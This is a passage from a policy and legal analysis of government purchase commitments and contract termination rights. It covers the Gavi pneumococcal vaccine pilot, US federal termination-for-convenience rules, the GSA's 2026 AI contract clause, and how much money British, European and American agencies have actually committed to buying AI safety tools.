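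GSK and Pfizer kept their contracts, and at the end of 2020 they were still charging $3.05 and $2.90 for their multi-dose vials. Judging by Gavi's delivery schedule, they had supplied enough doses by the end of 2019 to earn nearly all of their $1.24 billion in top-ups. A cheaper rival could therefore threaten only their later sales at the long-term price.

Those sales were less secure because each country chose its own vaccine. Hardly any switched at first. At the end of 2020, 50 countries were using Pfizer's vaccine, nine were using GSK's, and only Uzbekistan was using Serum's, although Kenya and Kyrgyzstan had asked to change by August 2021. GSK was at greater risk than Pfizer because most of its demand came from a few large countries. The evaluators warned that GSK might leave the market if it lost them.

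New orders also became more political. UNICEF could award Serum a contract only if forecast demand rose, which it did when Indonesia asked in January 2020 for access to the commitment's prices. Gavi staff admitted that they had tried to steer countries towards Serum to create enough demand for a final contract. One staff member said that Indonesia had already chosen Pfizer's vaccine and did not want to discuss the alternative. An established manufacturer complained that the steering was not fair competition. Gavi had not broken any contract, but a buyer that fixes the price and leaves the quantity to others can still strongly influence who gets the orders.

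Serum was unhappy too. The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020) reported that $262 million of the fund was still unallocated when Serum qualified, and that Serum received $75 million of it. The donors had always planned to close the pilot at the end of 2020 and decided against an extension. They divided the remaining money, a little under $190 million, between a similar scheme for COVID-19 vaccines and Gavi's ordinary pneumococcal programme. Serum's executive director, who had attended almost every meeting about the commitment, said he was extremely depressed by the outcome.

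The World Bank's account thus protected suppliers that had contracts much better than companies still developing a vaccine. Once no supplier had a claim on the money, the donors could agree to spend it on something else. The rules could also change, and in Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), Gavi and the Bank revised the offer to manufacturers and the committee's charter less than two years after signing them. A company that expects to take eight years to develop a verification device should look closely at the offer's closing date and at who can amend the offer, because it will have no contract for most of that time.

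### Whether the donors paid too much

The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that the donors were rewarding companies for vaccines that already existed. GSK and Pfizer had brought theirs to market just before the first contracts began. Kremer and colleagues reply that when a product is this close to completion, the aim of a commitment is to get factories built.

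That is a fair defence of the subsidy, but it implies that the pilot was a weak test of whether a purchase commitment can bring about an invention. All five manufacturers the evaluators interviewed said the commitment had not noticeably sped up their research. An earlier evaluation, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), had reached the same conclusion about early-stage vaccines. Even Serum had a grant from the Gates Foundation. The clearest innovation was in packaging. Pfizer and GSK developed four-dose vials, and one of them said it would not have done so without the commitment. The pilot is therefore better evidence for a commitment to buy network taps than for one to buy a new security processor.

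MSF also argued that the $3.50 ceiling was too high. It thought the donors could have set a lower one if manufacturers had disclosed more about their costs, and it noted that prices fell by only about 15% in ten years. Kremer and colleagues answer that the relevant price is the lowest one at which the firms would take part. That may be well above the cost of production, for instance because a manufacturer fears that richer countries will demand the same discount. Gavi's price was far below the $12 or more a dose that lower-income countries in the Americas paid.

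They also calculated how much risk a donor should take to get a better price. A ceiling of $2 would have saved $1.50 a dose. If other health programmes save a year of healthy life for $1,638, the average income per head in Gavi's countries at the time, that saving would buy about 0.0009 healthy years. Without the vaccine, about 0.061 healthy years would be lost per dose, after allowing for what else the money could do. On these figures, the lower ceiling makes sense only if the chance of manufacturers refusing it is less than 1.5%.

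This argument depends heavily on what else the money could buy. If other programmes could save a healthy year of life for $150, the donors should have accepted a 25% risk of refusal. Kremer and colleagues themselves think at least one of the firms would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both continued at lower prices. The donors may well have overpaid, although at the time they had no reliable way to find out by how much.

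Another complaint was that large companies gained most. Pfizer received $698 million from the fund and GSK $540 million, together 94% of the subsidy and more than twice what they said they had spent on capacity. In their defence, they also supplied nearly all the doses, and the same formula applied to every firm. The evaluators described such objections as more "ideological" than factual. That seems a little unfair, because countries that become too rich for Gavi's support eventually pay the whole price themselves.

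Critics called the commitment a giveaway for years, and buyers pressed for lower prices, but GSK's price cut reduced the value of its first contract by only about 6%.

### What the promise depended on

The World Bank's guarantee protected suppliers against the risk that donors would change their minds, and the formula left little to dispute once a vaccine had qualified. The early top-up was at least as important, because it reduced how much a supplier still had at stake over time. The verification device from the earlier example shows the effect. If the government pays a flat £5,000 for each device and each costs £2,000 to produce, the firm needs 4,000 of its 6,000 sales to recover its £12 million. If the government instead pays £13,000 for each of the first 1,200 and £3,000 for each of the rest, it still spends £30 million, but the firm breaks even after about 1,090 sales.

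The buyer would then take on more of the risk. If researchers found a way to defeat the device after the first 1,200 deliveries, the government would have spent £15.6 million on equipment it could not use. Gavi's donors could accept this sort of risk because pneumococcal vaccine is an unusually stable product. Serum's vaccine could qualify in 2020 against a profile written before the launch, and countries still wanted the older vaccines. A device specified today might have to work with several new generations of AI chips over ten years, so a ten-year obligation to supply the same product would make little sense.

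Demand for vaccines is also fairly easy to predict, since it depends mostly on how many children are born and how many doses each one needs, but Gavi's forecasts were repeatedly too high. In 2018, new estimates of vaccination rates and stocks in Nigeria alone were enough to reduce the year's purchases. Gavi has also considered that countries may move from three doses per child to two, which would cut their demand by a third. Secure PCV's *What's new in pneumococcal disease control?* (2026) describes growing pressure on vaccine budgets and lists simplified dosing schedules among recent advances. Demand for verification hardware could be far more erratic, particularly if it depends on an international agreement not yet signed.

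GSK and Pfizer could accept a small guaranteed quantity because they had other customers. Gavi's 73 countries made up only about a tenth of the world market by value, and GSK's new plant in Singapore also made vaccines for other buyers. A firm that builds verification devices for one government has no other customers, so it would need a much larger guaranteed minimum to make the same investment safely.

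## The buyer's legal right to end a contract

Gavi's suppliers had a guarantor behind their contracts, but contracts with the United States government usually let it stop buying whenever it likes. Lawyers call this right termination for convenience, because an agency can use it even when the supplier has done nothing wrong. It grew out of wartime buying, when the government needed to cancel orders for shells once a war ended.

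A private company that cancels an order without a right to do so would generally owe the seller the profit the seller lost. A federal agency that terminates a contract for convenience owes much less, and it can also end the contract in other ways, some of which cost it nothing.

### How termination for convenience works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases and prescribes a termination clause for nearly all of them. Under the standard clause for fixed-price contracts, 52.249-2, the government's contracting officer can end all or part of the work after deciding that this is in the government's interest. The supplier then receives the contract price for everything it has delivered. For unfinished work, it receives its costs so far, including start-up costs, and a reasonable profit on them. It can also claim the expense of winding up, such as settling with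 subcontractors.

The total, excluding those winding-up expenses, cannot exceed the contract price. If the supplier would have lost money on the whole contract, the government allows no profit and reduces the settlement in proportion. The regulation also rules out "anticipatory profits", the profit on work the supplier never did.

Clause 52.212-4 sets a simpler formula for commercial products and services. The supplier receives a share of the price equal to the share of the work it has done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. It can prove these charges from its ordinary business records, which the clause gives the government no right to audit. Monitoring software that companies also buy would normally fall under this clause, but a device built for one government might not.

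The commercial formula suits a service delivered in steady instalments but not hardware, because most of the spending on hardware comes before the first delivery, and it is unclear what percentage of the work a firm has done when it has a finished design but no devices. In *SWR, Inc.* (2014), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears suppliers' disputes with the military, held that the "reasonable charges" could include costs not covered by the percentage, to compensate the supplier fairly, though a supplier still has to argue for each of these costs.

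The Trump administration began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025, and agencies have been using interim texts since. The Department of Homeland Security described its new version of Part 49, which covers terminations, as an update for clarity and usability. In June 2026 the FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies responsible for the regulation, proposed twelve formal rules that together cover the entire regulation.

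The changes proposed for Part 49 are mostly procedural, but they could cost a small company money. A supplier would have 90 days after a termination to submit its claim, instead of a year, and would need to request any extension within the first 60. According to a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026), the supplier would still have to provide all the same information, including every subcontractor's claims, so it might settle with subcontractors too early or submit estimates that later expose it to accusations of false claims. Audits of large claims would become discretionary, which could speed up payment. The deadline would not apply directly to commercial contracts, but contracting officers might adopt it anyway.

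Other transaction agreements fall outside the FAR. The Defense Department and a few other agencies use them for research and prototypes, and the two sides negotiate the terms for ending them. A supplier could therefore ask for a fixed exit payment, or ask that the government have no right to terminate for convenience. The government usually wants that right, however. It also often pays by completed milestone, so a firm should agree in advance on what it will receive if the agency leaves partway through one.

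Another attraction of other transaction agreements is that the Defense Department may award the production contract without a new competition if it held one for the prototype and the supplier completed the prototype successfully. However, the department has no duty to award that contract. The Contract Disputes Act, the usual basis for claims against an agency, generally does not cover other transactions, so the agreement needs its own procedure for disputes.

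### Leaving without a termination

An agency can often let the contract run out. Many federal contracts have a short base period followed by several options that let the government buy more at an agreed price. The supplier must deliver if the agency exercises an option, but the agency does not have to exercise it. Before doing so, the contracting officer must find that money is available, that the need still exists, and that the option is the best way to meet it. A contract announced as "five years" may therefore assure the supplier of only one year of business, followed by four optional years.

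In an indefinite-quantity contract, the agency orders what it needs up to a ceiling but must buy only a guaranteed minimum. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires this minimum to be more than nominal, because otherwise the government would have promised nothing, but it should not exceed what the agency is "fairly certain to order". In *Travel Centre v. Barram* (2001), a travel agency whose contract guaranteed it only $100 complained that it had received far less business than the government's estimates had led it to expect. The appeals court held that the government owed nothing beyond the minimum.

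The guaranteed minimum is enforceable. In *Maxima v. United States* (1988), an agency ordered less than its minimum and paid the difference. A year after the contract ended, it asked for the money back, arguing that it had in effect terminated for convenience. The court refused to let the agency change a contract that had already ended. However, a supplier that sues over an unfilled minimum recovers its actual loss, not the full price. If an agency guaranteed 2,000 devices at £5,000 each and ordered none, a firm that had not yet spent the £2,000 needed to make each one would be owed about £6 million, not £10 million. An agency can also terminate for convenience while the contract is still running, and the firm then receives a settlement under the formulas above.

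The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the funds, unless another law allows it. Congress provides much of an agency's money for a single year, and the agency must normally spend it on that year's needs. In *Leiter v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that leases signed for several years without the necessary appropriations did not bind the government after the first year. Contracts that start before funds are available usually include a clause under which the government owes nothing until they are.

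The supplier has more protection once Congress has appropriated enough money to pay its contract. In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), an agency had enough money to pay any one of its contractors in full, but not all of them. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay them all, since a contractor cannot be expected to track how an agency divides its budget.

Multi-year contracts deal with this problem more directly. The agency agrees to buy for up to five years, but each later year depends on new funding. If the funding does not come, the agency cancels the remaining years and owes a cancellation charge, up to a limit called the cancellation ceiling. The charge covers start-up costs that the supplier planned to recover over the full term, such as special tooling and engineering before production, plus a reasonable profit on those costs. It does not cover profit on the cancelled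 work. The ceiling falls each year as the supplier recovers more of its costs through deliveries.

Civilian agencies that fund only the first year of a contract must also set aside the estimated cost of ending it. Among ordinary American arrangements, this is the closest to an exit payment funded in advance.

### What the device firm would recover

Suppose the buyer in the earlier example is an American agency, with the sums left in pounds for comparison. The firm spends £12 million on development, then makes 6,000 devices for £2,000 each and sells them for £5,000 each. How much it recovers depends mainly on whether it did the development under the contract or beforehand with its own money.

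If the contract orders the development, the £12 million is a cost of performing the contract. An agency that terminates just before production starts owes that sum and a reasonable profit. In setting the profit, the contracting officer can consider the rate the firm would have earned on the whole job, which is 25% (£6 million on costs of £24 million). That would allow a profit of up to £3 million on the £12 million. The firm has no claim to the remaining £3 million of profit it had expected.

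If the firm developed the device before signing, it has almost no claim to the £12 million. The FAR allows costs from before the contract only if the firm incurred them in anticipation of that award and had to incur them to meet the delivery schedule. Years of speculative research would rarely qualify. This is a serious problem for advance purchase commitments, because a promise to buy a finished product may become a contract only when the product exists.

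The figures in the table are for a firm that has no half-made devices when the agency leaves. The two termination rows use the standard fixed-price formula. The multi-year contract is for 2,000 devices a year and has an £8 million ceiling after the first year.

| How the agency leaves | Paid for deliveries | Further payment if the contract covers development | Firm's result in that case | Firm's result if it had already developed the device |
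|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminates before production | £0 | £12m, plus up to £3m profit | £0 to £3m | −£12m |
| Terminates after 3,000 devices | £15m | £6m, plus up to £1.5m profit | £3m to £4.5m | −£3m |
| Declines an option after 3,000 devices | £15m | None | −£3m | −£3m |
| Cancels a multi-year contract after 2,000 devices | £10m | Up to £8m | £2m | −£6m |
| Buys all 6,000 | £30m | None | £6m | £6m |

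An unexercised option is the worst of these exits for a firm whose contract covers development. If the agency buys 3,000 devices and declines the option, the firm is £6 million to £7.5 million worse off than if the agency had bought the same number and terminated halfway, because the firm receives no termination settlement. The firm can protect itself by recovering all of the development cost in the base period. With a base order of 3,000, it would have to charge at least £6,000 a device, and could then offer a much lower price for devices bought under the option.

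Under the commercial formula, the amount the firm receives depends on how the two sides measure progress. After 3,000 devices, the firm would receive £15 million in total if progress is measured by deliveries, since it has made half of them, or £22.5 million if it is measured by spending, since it has spent £18 million of its planned £24 million, or 75%. Before production starts, the same two measures would give it nothing and £15 million. Specifying the measure in the contract could be worth more to the firm than months of negotiating the price.

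The settlement also limits hold-up. If the contract covers development, the firm can refuse a price cut and take £12 million to £15 million for its work so far. It would accept no less than £4,000 to £4,500 per device, since a lower price would leave it worse off than termination would.

### Leaving for a lower price

*Torncello v. United States* (1982) was about a Navy contract for the upkeep of military housing in San Diego. The Navy had promised its supplier all the pest control work, but gave the work to another source, which the Navy had known was cheaper when it signed the contract. The supplier sued. The government argued that the court should act as if the Navy had terminated for convenience, because it could have done so, and that the supplier would then receive nothing for pest control because it had not done any.

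The Court of Claims rejected this. Its lead opinion reasoned that a buyer who can walk away for any reason and owe nothing has not really promised anything. The government could use the clause only if circumstances had changed since the two sides made their bargain, and a lower price it already knew about did not count as a change.

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit narrowed the *Torncello* rule considerably in *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996). The Army Corps of Engineers had hired a company to demolish an abandoned military site in Michigan. The Corps then found far more asbestos than it had estimated, ended the contract, and invited new bids. The trial court applied *Torncello* and awarded the company damages. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that a termination is improper only if the agency acts in bad faith or clearly abuses its discretion. It read *Torncello*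 as a case about a government that never meant to keep its promise. It added that the extra asbestos would have been enough of a change to justify the termination even under the older test.

An agency that signs honestly and later finds a cheaper device can therefore probably end the contract. *Krygoski* did not involve a rival's lower price, and a court might still object if the agency's only aim was to force a discount. But courts presume that officials act in good faith, and the supplier needs clear and convincing evidence that they did not. In its April 2026 *Gov Con Update*, the law firm Morgan Lewis noted a case that could further define bad-faith claims if it got past the pleading stage.

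If the agency ends the contract, the strength of the firm's claim depends mostly on what the agency knew at signing. If an official had already received a rival's quote for £3,000 a device but signed at £5,000 to keep a supplier in reserve, the firm might have a good case. If the quote arrived six months after signing, the firm would probably get only its settlement.

### When Congress changes the law

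During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators wanted healthy institutions to take over failing ones. They couldn't afford to pay for every rescue, so they let the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill towards the capital the law required. The buyers could write it off over several decades. In 1989 Congress largely stopped the practice. Many of the buyers suddenly had too little capital, and regulators seized some of them.

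In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress could change the rules, but the regulators had in effect promised that the government would bear the cost if they changed. Justice Souter pointed out in the lead opinion that paying compensation would not stop Congress from regulating banks.

The government relied on the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it does not owe damages when a public and general law happens to interfere with one of its contracts. In the standard case, *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the Army and lost money because a government embargo on rail freight delayed delivery. He recovered nothing because the embargo applied to everyone. Souter thought the 1989 law was different because a substantial part of its effect was to release the government from its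 own promises. Other justices in the majority reached the same result on the simpler ground that the promise was clear enough to enforce.

A general export control that happened to delay the device firm's deliveries would resemble *Horowitz*, while a law that cancelled the government's verification purchases would be much closer to *Winstar*. But *Winstar* is of limited help to ordinary suppliers, because the rescue agreements in that case had no convenience clause. An agency that loses its authority to buy devices can usually terminate under such a clause and pay the standard settlement. *Winstar* matters most when the government has promised something other than a purchase, such as a certain regulatory treatment, or has signed an agreement without the clause.

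### British and European contracts

In Britain, a public authority has a right to end a contract without cause only if the contract grants one. The Procurement Act 2023 adds an implied right to terminate a public contract if the award or a later change seriously broke the Act's rules, or if the supplier or one of its subcontractors has since become excluded or open to exclusion, for example on national security grounds. The authority must first tell the supplier why and give it a chance to respond. An authority that ends a contract without either right can owe ordinary damages, including lost profit. Government standard terms usually prevent this by letting the authority end the contract on notice, and the supplier's exit payment then depends on those terms.

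Framework contracts in the European Union set prices and terms for later orders, normally for up to four years. Under a 2021 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, *Simonsen & Weel*, the buyer must publish a maximum quantity or value, and the framework has no further effect once orders reach it. The maximum does not oblige the buyer to order anything. If a buyer terminates an order it has already placed, national law mostly determines the consequences. French authorities, for instance, can terminate in the general interest, but they must compensate the supplier for lost profit unless the contract provides otherwise. This is more generous to suppliers than the American rule.

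### The American clause for AI purchases

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for buying AI. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It let the government suspend use of an AI system until the supplier dealt with performance problems. If an agency ended the contract because the system breached a set of "Unbiased AI Principles", the supplier would owe "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no upper limit.

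This reverses the usual exit payment, so the supplier pays the buyer. It applies only when the buyer terminates for cause, meaning because of the supplier's failure. But the principles required a system to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan, and an agency might find fault with almost any language model on those grounds.

GSA changed the terms in June after objections from industry. The supplier would owe the costs only if it failed to fix the problem after specific written notice, and the government would have to disclose enough for the supplier to understand the complaint. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) said this would probably improve due process. The contracting officer would also cap the costs at a percentage of the contract's value. However, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk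 and Robbins, 2026) pointed out that suppliers would have to ensure that their systems met the principles, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts".

Suppliers were still unhappy. The draft left the percentage blank for each officer to fill in, so bidders could not work out their exposure. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft neither defined a failure to remediate nor gave suppliers a fixed period to remediate, and suggested 30 or 60 days. It also objected that a company could be liable for the behaviour of a model somebody else had trained, even if the company had configured everything correctly.

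Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. At a listening session in July, Palantir's head of government contracting warned that agencies might have to buy the most advanced systems through other channels. According to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026), GSA's Laura Stanton gave the agency's reasons at the same event: the government had to protect people's data, and agencies needed to be able to adopt AI quickly and with confidence.

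The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that the clause caps the supplier's liability at 25% of the affected order. It drops most of the language about unbiased AI and instead requires suppliers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. However, the government can now suspend use "at any time", and the earlier wording about performance problems is gone. A monitoring company that charged by usage could lose its income during a suspension without receiving a termination settlement.

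The clause leaves the ordinary right to terminate for convenience in place. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause supplements the standard commercial terms but overrides the supplier's own commercial agreements. A company that relies on a cancellation fee in its usual licence should therefore make sure the fee does not conflict with the clause.

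The GSA clause also makes it cheaper for the government to switch suppliers. Suppliers must help the government to export its data and move to another service, and must delete any custom version of the model when the contract ends. The trade association had objected to the June draft's ban on charging extra for help with switching. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) links the suppliers' duties to a wider federal policy against dependence on one vendor. That policy is sensible for taxpayers, but it reduces the difficulty of switching, which might otherwise keep a supplier in place.

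The clause covers an AI safety tool only if a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into it or comes out of it. An automated red-teaming system that an agency runs on its own data would probably be covered. A network tap would not be, and neither would a language model that an evaluator uses only for its own internal administration.

MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported that contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, and that GSA would do this for its large schedule contracts by mass modification. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), which covered an earlier plan to do the same, warned that suppliers would have 60 days to accept and that GSA could decline the next option period of any that refused. The agency can thus use an unexercised option to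 change a contract's terms as well as to leave the contract. The terms may change again, since GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and plans a formal rulemaking.

### Narrowing the right to leave

Leaving the termination-for-convenience clause out of an ordinary FAR contract does not remove the government's right to end the contract. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had ended a contract to build housing at Fort Polk, Louisiana, when it decided to close the base. The contract had no convenience clause, and the builder claimed its lost profit. The Court of Claims held that the regulations required the clause and treated it as part of the contract. An agency can approve a formal departure from the regulations, but a contracting officer cannot create one by omitting the clause by mistake.

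The Federal Acquisition Regulation has traditionally given agencies more freedom in commercial contracts, letting them adapt many of the standard terms, including the one on termination, to normal market practice. A supplier could propose, for example, that an agency ending the contract early pay £12 million, less £2,000 for each device already delivered. The supplier would have to show that these amounts were a fair estimate of its loss, because courts do not enforce penalties. The agency would need money to cover the payments, since an open-ended promise to compensate a supplier generally violates the Antideficiency Act.

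A simpler option is to make development a priced item in the contract, with its own payments. The agency then buys a design and a working prototype first and devices second, and the firm recovers most of its £12 million even if the agency never buys the devices. This is probably the most useful change for a small supplier, although it moves the risk of technical failure to the government and turns part of the commitment into push funding.

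An agency could also guarantee a larger minimum, such as the 4,000 devices at which the firm breaks even, but it can hardly be "fairly certain to order" a device that nobody has built. Multi-year contracts have a similar problem, because the Defense Department can use them only for products with a stable design and no excessive technical risk. Those conditions would suit network taps better than a new security processor.

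The contract could also restrict the agency's reasons for terminating. It might bar the agency from terminating solely to buy the same device at a lower price, though this departure from the standard clause would need approval. Or it might record that the agency knew of no cheaper source when it signed. This would not prevent a termination, but it would give the firm useful evidence if the statement turned out to be false.

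Congress could lift most of these limits for a particular programme by authorising a longer contract without a convenience clause, setting the exit payment, and appropriating money that does not expire at the end of the year. A later Congress could repeal that law, but a supplier that had already signed a contract under it would have a strong claim for damages under *Winstar*.

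## Announced sums and guaranteed sums in purchases of AI safety work

Governments have bought AI safety work mainly through short research contracts, pilot projects and agreements that let them order as much or as little as they like. They have sometimes announced sums of hundreds of millions of pounds or dollars, but a supplier can usually count on only a small fraction of that before it starts work, and sometimes nothing. Some of these sums are the ceilings of signed agreements, and others are budgets for suppliers that a department has not yet chosen.

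### Britain's Sovereign AI scheme

Sovereign AI is a British government unit that invests in AI start-ups much as a venture capital fund would. On 31 August 2026 it opened a scheme to buy research and development from small companies. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced four competitions, on health service productivity, efficient computing, AI for defence, and the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each contract can be worth £250,000 to £10 million, although Sovereign AI expected most to be around £1 million to £3 million (*Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*, 2026).

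In April, Sovereign AI's *Request for Information* put the total at £80 million and proposed contracts of up to £5 million, lasting 12 to 24 months. The launch raised the total to £100 million, and the autumn Budget added another £80 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). At £1 million to £3 million each, £180 million would pay for 60 to 180 contracts. But the government describes the total as "up to" £180 million and has not reserved any stated share for agent security.

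Sovereign AI runs the agent security competition with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on cyber security. In *Offer Beyond Investment*, Sovereign AI asks applicants for a method, ideally automated, that would help an organisation's head of information security judge the risks of a specific agent in a specific setting. The method should cover cyberattacks and resilience. Applicants may also, or instead, propose architecture, monitoring and controls that make agents safer.

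This would suit companies that make evaluations or monitoring software. None of the four competitions is for chip verification devices or network taps. The computing competition covers new hardware, but its purpose is to make public computing cheaper and more efficient. The scheme is also limited to technology past early research, which would probably rule out a new security processor for AI chips even if a suitable competition existed.

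The payment terms are fairly generous to small companies. Applicants need no minimum turnover or cash reserves, and they may receive money upfront if they have a genuine cash-flow problem. An older British programme, Contracts for Innovation, covers all of a project's costs but pays when milestones are completed, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Contracts for Innovation ACT Call 1 briefing slides* (2026).

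The difference can determine whether a small firm can take part. Suppose a company wins a £2 million contract with four equal milestones over 18 months and spends the money evenly. It must spend £500,000 of its own funds before the first payment, and over £200,000 more if officials take two months to approve the milestone. An upfront payment would remove most of that burden. However, Sovereign AI offers this only "where appropriate", so a company should not budget for it until the terms are in writing.

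Companies also keep the intellectual property they create and can sell the results to anyone. Under the April proposal, the government would keep the right to use whatever a company developed during the project. Sovereign AI said this right was meant to comply with procurement law and preserve knowledge, not to profit from the property.

Even so, a right of use could reduce later sales. If it covers the whole public sector indefinitely, departments could keep using monitoring software without buying another licence, and would pay only for updates and support. If it covers only the pilot, the company can still sell them licences. The right matters less for hardware, because the government would still have to pay someone to make each device. The agent security brief also prefers solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source frameworks. That is reasonable for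 a public safety measure, but a company that also publishes its own code will need a source of income other than licences.

The April proposal described the output as a demonstrator that proves a concept, not a final commercial product. The launch announcement offered companies "a credible route to wider adoption". Neither document promised that a department would buy the finished tool, and neither set an exit payment if a department ended a project early. A company should therefore check its contract for the notice period and what it would receive if a department left between milestones.

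Research contracts of this kind are called pre-commercial procurement, and European practice generally keeps them separate from any later purchase at scale. A department that liked the result would therefore probably have to hold a new competition before buying it in quantity. The Pentagon's prototype agreements, described earlier, make that later purchase easier.

Sovereign AI announced its first two awards on 2 December 2026, and neither was for agent security. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, Arondite, a defence technology company, won £3.1 million for software that will let the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword, which makes AI cheaper to run, won £2 million to give the government access to openly available models on British infrastructure for 18 months. The two contracts are worth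 £5.1 million, just under 3% of the announced total. The scheme is only three months old and its next round opens on 7 December, so the low share is weak evidence of how much it will eventually spend.

Arondite's award also shows that it will be hard to judge whether the scheme creates new suppliers. The Royal Navy and other forces already used the company's platform, Arondite had recently won a separate Navy contract worth several million pounds, and its staff had tripled to 80 within the year. It would very likely have kept growing without this contract. Innovate UK Business Connect advertises in its slides that businesses in the older programme had average annual sales growth of 30%, but these companies already had promising technology, and the slides don't compare them with similar firms that did not win contracts.

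### Contracts for the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute does much of its testing itself and pays outside organisations for some of the rest. Its contracts are public, small and mostly short-term.

In September 2023, the government taskforce that grew into the institute hired the security company Trail of Bits to develop evaluations of AI systems' hacking abilities. The award notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), values the contract at £406,100 with no options. The title places the work in months two and three of a longer project. DSIT held no competition because it said that, for technical reasons, only Trail of Bits could do the work.

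The largest of the institute's contracts discussed here went to Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025 for research and evaluations of AI systems' cyber and autonomous abilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million, but does not explain the difference. If the larger figure is a ceiling, the department could pay half of it or less without breaking any promise. The notice also lists no options and no end date.

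A smaller contract, with RAND Europe, was for methods of identifying and monitoring the risks that advanced AI poses to critical national infrastructure. DSIT (2026) valued it at £348,959 over six months, from January to July 2026. That is about £58,000 a month, enough to fund a small team but not to develop a product as well.

These contracts carry little risk of hold-up, because the supplier works in stages and has little earlier investment for the buyer to exploit. They are also short, which leaves little time for a change of government or policy. In that sense they are quite durable, but mainly because they commit the buyer to so little. An organisation with 20 employees would need a steady succession of them and would have to compete again for nearly every one.

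DSIT received 18 bids for the contract that Rethink Priorities won, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations. Before the award, a bidder with an average chance of winning could expect about £278,000 of revenue (£5 million divided by 18), or £139,000 if the department spent only its initial estimate. Investors who read about a £5 million contract for AI evaluations should have discounted its value in the same way when assessing a company that was only planning to bid.

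The institute's budget is growing much faster than one would guess from these contracts. techUK, which represents British technology companies, counted more than £415 million for AI security in the autumn 2026 Budget, including £120 million for the institute, £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £70 million for a centre for software vulnerabilities, and £60 million for a cyber defence programme. Some of the money will no doubt reach outside suppliers, but none of these lines commits the government to buying a particular tool. The institute could also spend its share on more staff and computing, and its own evaluators would then do work that a private company might have hoped to sell.

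DSIT has also paid to encourage new tools more directly. In January 2026 it published *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a notice for a new research centre that will help others create testing and evaluation tools and will study how to measure highly capable AI systems. This is push funding, so the companies that build those tools will still have to find customers.

### The European tender and the Pentagon's testing agreement

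In 2025 the European AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety. It estimated the total value of the six lots at €9.08 million. Five lots each covered one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. The sixth was for software and infrastructure to evaluate AI agents.

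This comes closer to buying tools than most of the British contracts do, because the office wants evaluations and software that it can use to enforce the EU's AI Act. It will keep needing them to assess new models for as long as the law remains in force. But the average lot is worth only about €1.5 million, and the winners will develop most of the product under the contract, rather than building a tool first and relying on the office to keep a promise to buy it.

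In 2022 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center set up blanket purchase agreements for testing and evaluating AI, reportedly with 79 vendors and a combined ceiling of $249 million, a much larger sum. A blanket purchase agreement sets terms in advance so that officials can place orders quickly, but it does not oblige them to place any. Unlike the indefinite-quantity contracts described earlier, it needs no guaranteed minimum.

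All the vendors share the $249 million ceiling. If the Pentagon spent the full amount and divided it equally, each vendor would receive about $3.2 million over the life of the agreement. But a few vendors might win most of the orders, and many might win none. A company that tells investors it has "a place on a $249 million contract" has only permission to compete for orders.

Vendors earn money from individual orders, which appear in federal spending records as agencies place them. The total ordered under this agreement is unconfirmed, so the $249 million is evidence only of how much testing the Pentagon thought it might want in 2022, not of how much it bought. An investor considering one of the 79 vendors should ask for its list of orders and the amount the government has committed to each.

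### Potential value and obligated money

US federal AI purchasing as a whole shows the same gap. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reported that federal AI contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which agencies had obligated, or legally committed to pay, $7.2 billion (about 8%). Most of the potential value was in contracts that depend on later orders.

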